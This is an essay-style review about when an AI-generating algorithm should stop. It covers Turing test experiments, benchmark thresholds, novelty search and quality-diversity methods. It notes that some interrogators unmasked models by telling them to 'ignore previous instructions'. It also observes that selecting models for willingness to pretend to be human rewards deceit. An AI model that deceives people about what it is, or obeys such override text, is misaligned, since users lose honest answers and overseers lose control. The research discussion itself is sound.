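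Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent that has learned from a teacher can safely do without one. In one example, the agent has to learn a hidden rule about whole numbers. The rule looks at the last three binary digits of a number, adds up some of them, and answers 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers:

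| Number | Binary | Rule A: add the last two digits | Rule B: use only the third digit from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| **6** | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 001 | 1 | 0 |

The question about 6 was wasted because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. Asking about 1 instead would have singled out one rule and made the agent's answers correct for every whole number. The agent could then have stopped after three questions with certainty.

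That certainty depends on knowing beforehand that only three digits matter. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out such facts from an arbitrary program that computes the relevant features. For example, a feature could be 1 if another program halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. If that program never halts, the feature is always 0 and there is nothing to learn about it. Determining whether the agent needs to ask about the feature would therefore require determining whether the program halts. This is a worst-case result, and Lu does not treat it as a limit on practical improvement. For many ordinary problems, the designers know which features matter.

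Lu also compared stopping rules in simulations with 8, 12 or 16 features, aiming for an error rate of at most 2 per cent. When a tenth of the inputs came from the full range of possibilities, a rule that stopped training once the learner's predictions were stable left the error rate too high in 193 of 600 trials. When that share was a hundredth, a rule that tested the learner on fresh examples ended training in 91 per cent of trials. The error rate never exceeded the target, though some of those learners were still wrong about rare inputs. A rule that required certainty but had to wait for informative examples ended training in only 5 per cent of trials. When the right questions were supplied in advance, the learner reached certainty every time.

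At best, a generator of general AI could test its product the way a learner is tested, on fresh examples. A large retest can show that the product probably does well on similar tasks. Showing that it can do everything general AI should do would require a description of all those tasks, which nobody has.

Coding agents face a small version of this problem. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that an agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B carried out 18 more commands after its own test first passed, mostly further tests and tidying up. These commands accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of such runs in one software framework and 66 per cent in another. Stopping every run at the best possible moment could save 73 to 90 per cent of the cost. About half of that saving would come from stopping as soon as the code was correct, and half from abandoning runs that never succeed, but the agent doesn't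 have the information it would need to do either. Stopping at the first passing test saves money, but with some agents it also lowers the quality of the code.

### The stopping problem of "Tong Agents"

A learner can also come to a halt because it has nothing left that it is able or willing to learn. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, call this the stopping problem. They describe an agent by three things that change as it learns:

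- **C**, its cognitive architecture, which chooses what to pursue and plans how.
- **U**, its skills, such as recognising objects or cooking.
- **V**, its values, from hunger and safety to responsibility for others.

He and colleagues have also developed the Tong test as a benchmark for this framework. A "Tong Agent" is an agent whose architecture, skills and values have reached human level. The stopping problem is the question of where such an agent's development would end.

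They use a monkey to illustrate the ways a generator could converge. The monkey's skills converge when its body and brain allow no more. It cannot learn to fly, for example, however useful flying would be. Its values converge when it sees no point in learning anything further. A group of monkeys could rub sticks together, for instance, but would not see the value of making fire. Its architecture converges when it can no longer find new values to pursue or new actions to try. Mathematically, skills converge if U(t) approaches a fixed limit over time, and likewise for V and C.

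An earlier version of the idea is the "halting problem of learning", which Yuan and Zhu (2023) defined for a teacher and a student in *Communicative Learning*. Zhu is an author of both papers. Both versions resemble Turing's halting problem only loosely. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Zhu and colleagues ask what state a learner settles into, and do not prove that this is undecidable.

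We can also learn little about real agents from their mathematics, because it starts from assumed equations of development. In the simplest case, each component x changes at a rate ax, so x(t) = x(0)eᵃᵗ. If every a is negative, every component shrinks to zero and the agent's development converges. This makes sense only if the components measure distance from the final state rather than skill. If any a is positive, development grows without limit. The framework doesn't determine which sign applies to a real system.

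The stopping problem is also separate from the Tong test. An agent could stop developing below human level and never pass, or it could pass and keep developing. A generator that used the test as its stopping rule would halt at the human-level threshold, so its product's limits might never be known.

Hegelich and colleagues object to treating the limit as final. In their view, it arises because He and colleagues let the agent develop only within a space of values and skills laid out in advance. They would give the agent a standing instruction to construct new purposes whenever it exhausts its existing ones. Each extension of its framework would have to preserve the reasoning that has proved sound so far and settle at least one question the old framework could not decide. Many extensions could meet both conditions, and Hegelich and colleagues accept that some would fail or introduce new contradictions.

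This proposal does not demonstrate that such a design works. By its own argument, the system needs a lasting external memory as well as an instruction built into a fixed design. It would also need a stall detector, since the instruction applies only once the existing purposes are exhausted. A pause could trigger the instruction too early, giving the agent new purposes while it could still learn from the old ones.

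## Is passing a human-imitation test a good place to stop?

Clune used the Turing test as an example of a target at which a generator would stop. No machine could pass it when he wrote in 2019. Language models have since passed a standard version, so we can now check what a generator with this stopping rule would have produced.

### Turing's game and its later rules

In 1950 Alan Turing described a game with three players who communicate only in writing. An interrogator questions a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man plays it.

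In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) read this as a comparison between two games. A machine that fools the interrogator in 30 per cent of its games passes if men also succeed in 30 per cent of theirs, but fails if men succeed in 45 per cent. The figures people usually quote come from Turing's separate prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Some later organisers treated this forecast as the rules of the test, with five-minute chats and a pass mark of 30 per cent.

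Those rules are easy to exploit. In 2014 the organisers of one event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, because a third of the judges took it for a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that made poor English and evasive answers seem plausible. *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) proposes that players should be educated adults or machines imitating them, that conversations should last 30 minutes or until the judge is certain, and that a machine compared directly with a human should have to win half the time. It also proposes a version in which machines must act as judges and recognise other machines, so that dodging questions is no longer enough.

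The meaning of a score also depends on the number of participants. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and compares it with a mental picture of a human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of such games, but real people passed in only 66 per cent. A score near 50 per cent in this test therefore doesn't mean that judges can't tell the two apart. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine side by side and knows that there is one of each, so guessing would produce a score of 50 per cent.

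### The pass of March 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version with 126 psychology students at their university and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human. Half of the 1,023 games contained eight messages or fewer.

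Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, with background such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine over the real person. The figures come from the fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

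| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5 with the character** | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| **LLaMa-3.1 with the character** | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| **LLaMa-3.1 without it** | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| **GPT-4.5 without it** | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| **ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s** | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| **GPT-4o without the character** | 17 | 25 | 21 |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, interrogators in both groups chose it over the real human significantly more often than chance. ELIZA served as a check that they were paying attention, since guessing would have led them to choose GPT-4.5 about half the time.

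Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and another 205 online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, compared with 65 per cent among online workers in the shorter games. The extra time may have helped the interrogators, but the difference could also be due to chance.

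### Harder versions

Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. In 37 games, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, and they suggest that short time limits may explain the passes in other tests. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so the choice of model could also explain the result.

A newer model did pass without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had expected it to fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count. The model wrote its own instructions from the description of the game that human players received, and the researchers did not write a character for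 it. The games were slow, though, and the questioning was not very thorough. Participants asked and answered questions at the same time, and the typical judge asked about five.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a machine a more specific task: imitating one particular person in front of that person's friends and colleagues. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's messages. Judges found it more convincing than a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the researcher, judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. The team reports that neither result differs reliably from chance.

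Small samples are a problem for a stopping rule. Jones and Bergen, like the Finnish researchers, count a model as passing if judges do not do significantly better than chance, which is easier to achieve with fewer judges. If judges can identify a product 65 per cent of the time, it would still pass a test with 20 judges about three times in four, because at least 15 would have to be right for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 200 judges, it would pass less than once in a hundred tries. This error adds to the false passes from testing many candidates. A generator would need a stricter rule, such as requiring enough evidence that judges are right less than 55 per cent of the time.

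### What a generator would have stopped with

A generator that used the five-minute, three-party test as its target would have stopped by March 2025, with a system about as capable as GPT-4.5. One way to judge that system is to compare it with the best AI systems from later that year.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, most of them past work by freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, seven months after the Turing test result, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 41.3 per cent, which Anthropic reported for its model Claude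 Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

So nearly all the measured progress on this kind of work came after the generator would have stopped. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4.5 was a chat model and the index tests agents that can use files and software. But it would be odd to call a product general AI when the best agents released after it still failed 39 out of 40 projects. Somebody could have noticed the problem, chosen a harder test and restarted the generator, but then a person would have been deciding when to stop, with the test determining only when they checked.

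The character a model is told to play can affect its score. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of games with one set of instructions and 73 per cent with another, although the network was the same. A generator close to the threshold could therefore stop because it had found a better character to play, with no gain in general ability. Jones and Bergen did a small search of this kind, trying five prompts and seven models before choosing the combinations that did best.

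### Does imitation require general ability?

The case for stopping at this test depends on the assumption that only a general AI could pass. *AI for the open world* (Bottou, 2019) gives the best reason to believe it. The judge can invent any task during the conversation, so designers cannot prepare the machine for a fixed list. The human witness wants to be recognised and will cooperate, so a machine that refuses a task reveals itself. The judge also doesn't need a scoring scheme for each task, only a sense of how well a person would do. On this view, the test compares the machine's versatility with a human's, and versatility is what a generator of general AI is supposed to produce.

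The argument requires judges to use their freedom in questioning, and most do not. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk, while only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators explained their choices mainly by the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. They chose ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, which is far more capable, so the score is a poor measure of general ability.

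Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks cannot fully explain a pass, because a winning machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. That is a demanding standard for conversation, but people show few of their abilities in five minutes of small talk, so a machine can match them there without being able to do their jobs. Segersven and Henttonen add in the test's favour that fluent conversation takes a great deal of unspoken knowledge about how a community lives. These points support treating a pass as evidence of one substantial skill, but not of general AI.

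A test's length limits the tasks a judge can set as well as the number of questions. The judge may ask for anything, but the witness can only do what a person could type before the time runs out. The longest Finnish game lasted 100 minutes, which is too short for a typical project from the Remote Labor Index.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so no generator will produce one, and Maudlin uses it only to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things. His more relevant example is a shopper who can normally recognise fruit at a glance but should look harder after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, a generator that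 keeps whatever scores best on an imitation test selects for passing the test, whether or not the system is intelligent. When such a system passes, that is weaker evidence of general ability than the same pass by a system that nobody had selected for passing.

### Could a general AI fail?

A human-imitation test can also be a bad stopping rule because an AI that is already intelligent may fail it. Edmonds and Gershenson, following the cognitive scientist Robert French, note that the Turing test checks specifically for human intelligence. An intelligent alien who did not know the judge's language would fail, and so might a person with influenza.

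A capable machine's strengths also give it away. If it multiplies two ten-digit numbers instantly, the judge knows what it is. In the 2025 experiment, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness human because it did not know something an AI would know. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. An AI that could do most cognitive work but did not hide its speed or knowledge would fail the test, and the generator that produced it would run on past general AI, searching for one that imitated people better.

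Defenders of the test can reply that a general AI should be able to work out what a human would say and then say it. This has become more plausible. Bergen thought that the models of 2025 could appear human but were less able to figure out how, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for the Finnish test and passed. But this only works if the AI is willing to pretend, and selecting for that willingness raises a safety concern about rewarding deceit.

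### How much depends on the judges

The same machine can pass with one group and fail with another. LLaMa-3.1 without the character won 47 per cent of games against online workers, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but only 26 per cent against students, which is clearly below chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life and current slang.

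Judges also have mistaken ideas about machines. In Finland, judgements that relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points. Judges who tested for known weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong, by 29 points. In the American games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. If people learned these methods, a product that passed this year could fail next year unchanged. A generator's threshold would then depend partly on what the public believed about AI.

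The natural remedy is to use expert judges, and some evidence suggests that they would be stricter. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not write convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Knowing about AI in general may help less. Participants who knew more about language models were better judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, but they were not consistently better in the three-party games, and no experts were recruited for those games. A test of several hours with specialists from many fields would be much harder to pass by style alone, but it would be expensive to run on every candidate and would still penalise any that were visibly better than the specialists.

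### Had general AI already arrived?

These objections would matter less if the models that passed were already general AI. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test study) and David Danks argued that current language models have human-level general intelligence. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, sets out their reasoning. General intelligence requires breadth across fields and real competence within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything or a human-like mind, since no individual person is perfect or has mastered everything. The four authors then compare the models with three levels of evidence:

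- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would exclude nearly all humans.

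Even if they are right, this does not support stopping at the Turing test. They treat the test as the lowest level of evidence and also base their conclusion on the levels above it. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". People can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without an exact boundary, but a generator that stops at a threshold needs one.

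Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject the conclusion that general AI has arrived. They argue that the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, that high scores on well-known tests do not establish this, and that developers increasingly train models for the tests. Their warning about tests applies fully to an AI-generating algorithm. Their claim that language models struggle with long tasks has become dated faster. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where half the projects took people more than 11.5 hours, has since reached 41.3 per cent. That is strong evidence of progress on long tasks, but an agent that fails more than half of its projects is not yet a reliable substitute for the people who did them.

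Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to judging models by behaviour at all. Vannacci argues that people built these models to predict text, and that this known mechanism already explains what they do. Establishing general AI would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. An AI-generating algorithm could never stop under this standard, because every program's behaviour follows from how it works. The same standard would apparently deny intelligence to people if neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour.

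### Other places to stop

Other thresholds would make a generator stop with very different products.

| Threshold | What would count as finished | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Five-minute imitation test** | An AI that strangers cannot tell from a person in a short chat | Long tasks and whatever judges do not ask about |
| **Imitation test of several hours with experts** | An AI that can pass for a person under specialist questioning | A general AI that cannot or will not pretend |
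| **Expert level of the *Nature* comment** | An AI that solves very hard problems in several fields | Reliability in unfamiliar situations |
| **A chosen score on the Remote Labor Index** | An AI that can deliver that share of a set of freelance projects | Work with other people and physical work |
| **General relativity from 1911 knowledge** | An AI that can repeat one great discovery in physics | Nearly every other ability |

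The Remote Labor Index comes closer than a chat to testing what people want from general AI, and an agent gains nothing by hiding its strengths. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with a client, work whose results take time to appear, and anything physical. Evaluators also have to examine each submission by hand, which would be slow for a generator that produced thousands of candidates.

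It is also unclear what score should end the run. No human could score 100 per cent, because the projects cover 23 categories of work and no freelancer is a professional in all of them. A single freelancer might complete only a few per cent of the projects, and AI agents passed that level some time ago. Defining general AI as matching humans at most cognitive tasks might suggest a score just over 50 per cent, but only if freelance projects were a fair sample of cognitive tasks. The Tong test, which also covers values, would have a different threshold.

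Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much higher threshold, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists already know the answer, so they could check the AI's theory without waiting years for experiments. But almost no human could pass this test. A generator with this threshold would probably keep running until its AI far exceeded ordinary human ability in physics, and that AI could still be unable to manage a freelance project.

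The test would also be hard to protect from contamination. The generator could not build on today's language models, because their training data includes relativity, and a modern model that wrote the training tasks might include hints unnoticed. Scores leak information whenever a search reuses a test, so the marking could guide the generator to Einstein's theory if it kept the candidates that came closest. Developers would have to reserve the test for a few finished candidates and use something else to choose them.

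## Does aiming at the target help the search reach it?

Keeping the final test out of the search protects the test. There is also an older argument that using the test to guide the search would not work. A search that always keeps the candidates closest to a distant goal may be less likely to reach that goal than one that ignores it. If so, a generator aimed at general AI could fail even with a perfect test.

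### Flat scores and misleading scores

A test of human-level ability may fail to guide the search because it gives every weak learner the same score, as in Stanley and Lehman's example of breeding bacteria by IQ test. Clune says such a test gives no guidance until the search already has something about as intelligent as a human child.

The other, worse failure is a score that distinguishes between candidates but favours the wrong ones, which the literature calls a "deceptive" objective. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they have to push their fingers further in, and a score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise that step. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led them to radar.

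The imitation test may itself mislead a search among weak candidates, since ELIZA scored about as well as the far more capable GPT-4o.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also by Lehman and Stanley, proposes that, as a general rule, the more ambitious the objective, the less useful its score is for guiding the search. The rule is based on experiments on small problems and has not been proved.

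### Two mazes

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments are the best-known test of whether aiming at a target helps a search reach it. Both mazes have dead ends that bring the robot close to the exit without letting it through. In the hard maze, the robot must move much farther from the exit before it can get there.

The aimed search rewarded closeness to the exit, while novelty search scored a finishing point x by its average distance from the k nearest finishing points of other robots:

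ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbouring points, and "dist" is the squared distance. The experiments used k = 15, but two neighbours are enough to show the effect. Suppose one robot finishes in a popular dead end, 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Another finishes in an empty corridor, 20 and 30 units from its neighbours, and scores (400 + 900)/2 = 650. If the dead end is nearer the exit, the first robot ranks higher on the distance score but lower in novelty search.

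The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley made the third maze by removing two outer walls from the hard one.

| What guided the search | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| **Closeness to the exit** | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| **Nothing (random choice of parents)** | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

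On the hard maze, aiming at the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search and the search aimed at the exit both always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the aimed search about 56,000. The two methods used the same algorithm and settings, so the difference came from how each one scored candidates.

Lehman and Stanley found a similar effect with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 for a search that rewarded distance. Walking needs a rhythm, but a robot that has just begun to swing its legs usually falls over, so a search that rewards distance tends to discard it.

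These results are less general than they may appear, because Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze so that a straight-line distance score would mislead the search. A score based on the length of the remaining route would have guided the search correctly at every step. However, calculating that score requires a map of the maze, and nobody has the equivalent of a map for general AI.

### Stepping stones on Picbreeder

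Nobody designed the search to be misleading on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Secretan, Beato and colleagues emphasise in *Picbreeder* that visitors could continue from images that other people had published. One line of descent led to a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them, but someone trying to breed a skull would probably have discarded them.

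Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when such an image becomes a target. They tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same software. This time a program chose the parents by comparing every candidate with the target image. Each generation had 150 candidates, compared with 15 on the website, and the search could run for up to 30,000 generations.

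| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs with the image as target |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple pattern** | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| **Crescent** | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| **Eye** | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| **Warp** | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| **Butterfly** | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| **Skull** | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The software could produce these images, since it had done so before. The formula that compared images also worked when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout for the simple pattern. The program then only had to find five connection strengths, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate formula would have made the eye harder to reach, because the eye's first seven or so generations looked nothing like an eye and such a formula would have penalised them more.

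The experiment doesn't show that a search without a target is better at reaching a chosen one. Picbreeder found one skull among thousands of images, and Woolley and Stanley chose it as a target afterwards. They say that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person. They accept this, and suggest judging such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things rather than by whether it can repeat a result.

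How this applies to a generator depends on how broad its target is. If very different systems would all count as general AI, the target is more like "some recognisable picture", which Picbreeder reached repeatedly. If only a few systems would count, it is more like a specific picture such as the skull, and an open-ended generator could run for a very long time without finding one. A human-imitation test narrows the target by excluding any general AI that doesn't behave like a person.

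Picbreeder had no overall target, but people made every choice. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues replaced those people with an AI model that can interpret images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They measured how widely the images spread across a space of visual features. According to the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the human collection scored 0.681. The AI scored 0.614 with its default settings, barely more than the 0.612 from random choices.

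Giving the AI 1,000 different personalities raised its score to 0.665, but the resulting collection also included many noisy patterns that people could not interpret. In a run where the AI remembered more of its past choices, its top-rated images were all lids of drinks cans. So a search without a target still needs something that can recognise a promising intermediate result, as people did on Picbreeder.

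### When novelty is too easy

Novelty search can also fail. With two of the maze's outer walls removed, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new each time without learning to get past an obstacle. The success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) makes the more general point that when there are very many possible behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort on ones that lead to nothing useful.

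The number of possible behaviours is only part of the explanation. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also compared robots by 200 points along their paths instead of just the last one, which vastly increased the number of distinguishable behaviours. Novelty search still found the exit about as fast. They suggest this is because its networks start small and grow, so simple behaviours come first. Success seems to depend on whether a robot has to learn something useful to do something new, which the outer walls ensured in this maze.

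This is a serious difficulty for a generator of general AI, because its space of possible behaviours has no obvious limits. A program can always produce another useless puzzle and another agent that solves it. POET uses filters to limit the search instead, and OMNI-EPIC uses a language model.

### A graded series of targets

Another reply to the case against aiming is that the tests can start easy and get harder. A sensible breeder would begin with a test that some bacteria could pass, rather than an IQ test, and make it harder as they improved. Schools do this with children, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that researchers often do it with evolving robots. They object that choosing the right series of tests requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. For example, the step-by-step curricula that Wang and colleagues compared with POET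 fell well short on the harder courses.

Scoring progress on a large and varied set of tasks would avoid having to choose a single path. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) gives a definition of generality that suggests such a score. For a given set of tasks, model A is more general than model B if A reaches a minimum standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every other task where B reaches the standard. The comparison can be used from the start because neither model has to be anywhere near human level.

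However, the second condition often makes it impossible to say whether A or B is more general. If A passes 60 tasks and B passes 50, but B does slightly better on one that both pass, neither counts as more general. A search could drop the condition and just count passes, which would always produce a score. But that score could be misleading, because the quickest way to pass a few more easy tasks may be a collection of narrow tricks that doesn't lead to further progress.

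The experiments that count against aiming at the target also tested a rather crude form of it. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that in most of them the rival method was a search guided by a single score. Few studies included multi-objective search, which keeps candidates that are good in different respects and so may escape some dead ends. Lehman and Stanley had argued in 2011 that extra objectives can help but can also make a problem harder.

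### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity algorithms are a compromise between the two approaches. They look for many different kinds of solution and try to make each kind as good as possible. The best-known is MAP-Elites, presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). For walking robots, the user might choose speed as the measure of quality, and height and weight as the features that should vary. The program divides the possible heights and weights into a grid of cells and then repeats these steps:

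1. Pick a robot from the archive and make a slightly altered copy.
2. Measure the copy's height, weight and speed.
3. Find the cell for its height and weight.
4. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already in the cell. Otherwise discard it.

A slow, heavy robot stays in the archive as long as no faster robot has the same build, so the archive preserves stepping stones that selecting for speed alone would eliminate. Selection within each cell still favors faster robots.

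The copy can belong in a different cell from its parent. Suppose the fastest short, light robot moves at 0.9 metres per second, and nothing derived from it does better. An altered copy of a tall, light robot turns out to be short, and its different gait lets it move at 1.2 metres per second, so it replaces the slower robot in the short, light cell. Clune calls this goal switching, and POET's transfers between obstacle courses are another example. The 2015 paper cites evidence that MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches aimed at those cells. So someone who wants only a fast, short, light robot may still do better by searching for the other kinds too.

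*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) traced the ancestors of successful robots to see whether stepping stones explain such results. These ancestors covered much more of the range of possible designs under MAP-Elites than under two rival algorithms. The variety and quality of a robot's ancestors also correlated with how well the search did, as the theory predicts, but this does not prove that the variety caused the success.

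Clune also reports successes on harder problems. A robot using such an archive could adapt to serious damage in one or two minutes, and Go-Explore, an enhanced version of MAP-Elites, solved two Atari games in which rewards are very rare.

People still have to choose the features, and the number of cells grows quickly with each one added. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Choosing features is also easier for a robot's body than for a mind. Clune proposed letting the environments define the cells, as POET does, but this brings back the problem of which environments to keep.

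A quality-diversity generator could still stop at a target by giving the final test to a few agents in its archive and halting when one passed.

### What evolution proves

Natural evolution is the main evidence that a search can produce general intelligence without targeting it. Evolution selected organisms for survival and reproduction, not for their potential to have intelligent descendants. It resembles quality diversity more than pure novelty search, because species compete within a way of life while new ways of life keep appearing.

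Evolution's path to human intelligence doesn't show that aiming for it would have been slower, because nobody has tested the alternative. Selecting bacteria by IQ test would have been useless, but a breeder who started with apes and selected the cleverest might have reached human intelligence faster than nature did. This fits Clune's view that aiming can work when the search is already close to the target.

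A bigger difficulty is the amount of computation needed. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, for all the animals alive at one time, by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that repeating the process in a single year would take a computer performing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between about 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ operations in total.

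The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Cotra's figure is five thousand trillion times as large. Estimates of evolution's computation are very rough and could be wrong in either direction. They count only the activity of nervous systems, so simulating the world around the animals would take more operations. But evolution was also inefficient. Each generation of animals took time to grow up, for example, and most of the computation went into creatures such as insects and worms. A designed search could skip much of this, as Clune expects, but nobody knows how much.

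Even these figures assume that one run would be enough. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent observers. If it succeeded on just one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet would still see an unbroken history of evolution from microbes to intelligent life, as they would if it succeeded everywhere. Our existence is therefore very little evidence about the odds. If they were one in a billion, a program that repeated evolution would need about a billion runs on average, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would become 10⁵⁰.

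Shulman and Bostrom also considered evidence that is less affected by this problem. Octopuses and crows can solve fairly hard problems, and their abilities evolved largely independently of ours. We could have existed without them, so their intelligence suggests that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to reach that level. This is weaker evidence about the later steps to language and science, because only one lineage is known to have taken them. So we know from evolution that an unaimed search can produce general intelligence, but not that a second search would be likely to do so with the resources we could obtain.

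### Learning to imitate people

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the argument against aiming at a target. Their developers chose an objective in advance, predicting the next piece of a human-written text, and trained networks on it rather than rewarding novelty and waiting for conversation to emerge. They then trained the models further on human ratings and other feedback. Some of these models now pass tests of how well they imitate humans.

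The prediction objective works because it gives weak learners a useful score, which an IQ test would not do for bacteria. The usual loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If there are 50,000 possible pieces, an untrained model gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8. If training raises that to 1 in 1,000, the loss falls to 6.9, even though the model still can't write a sentence and every judge would recognise it as a machine. The loss can also be used to work out which changes to the weights would help further.

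This refutes the general rule Lehman and Stanley drew from their maze experiments: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Passing for a human in conversation was among the most ambitious goals in computer science, and developers reached it by pursuing a fixed score for years. Their success also shows that a generator with this target would not have needed open-ended search, at least if it had human text to learn from.

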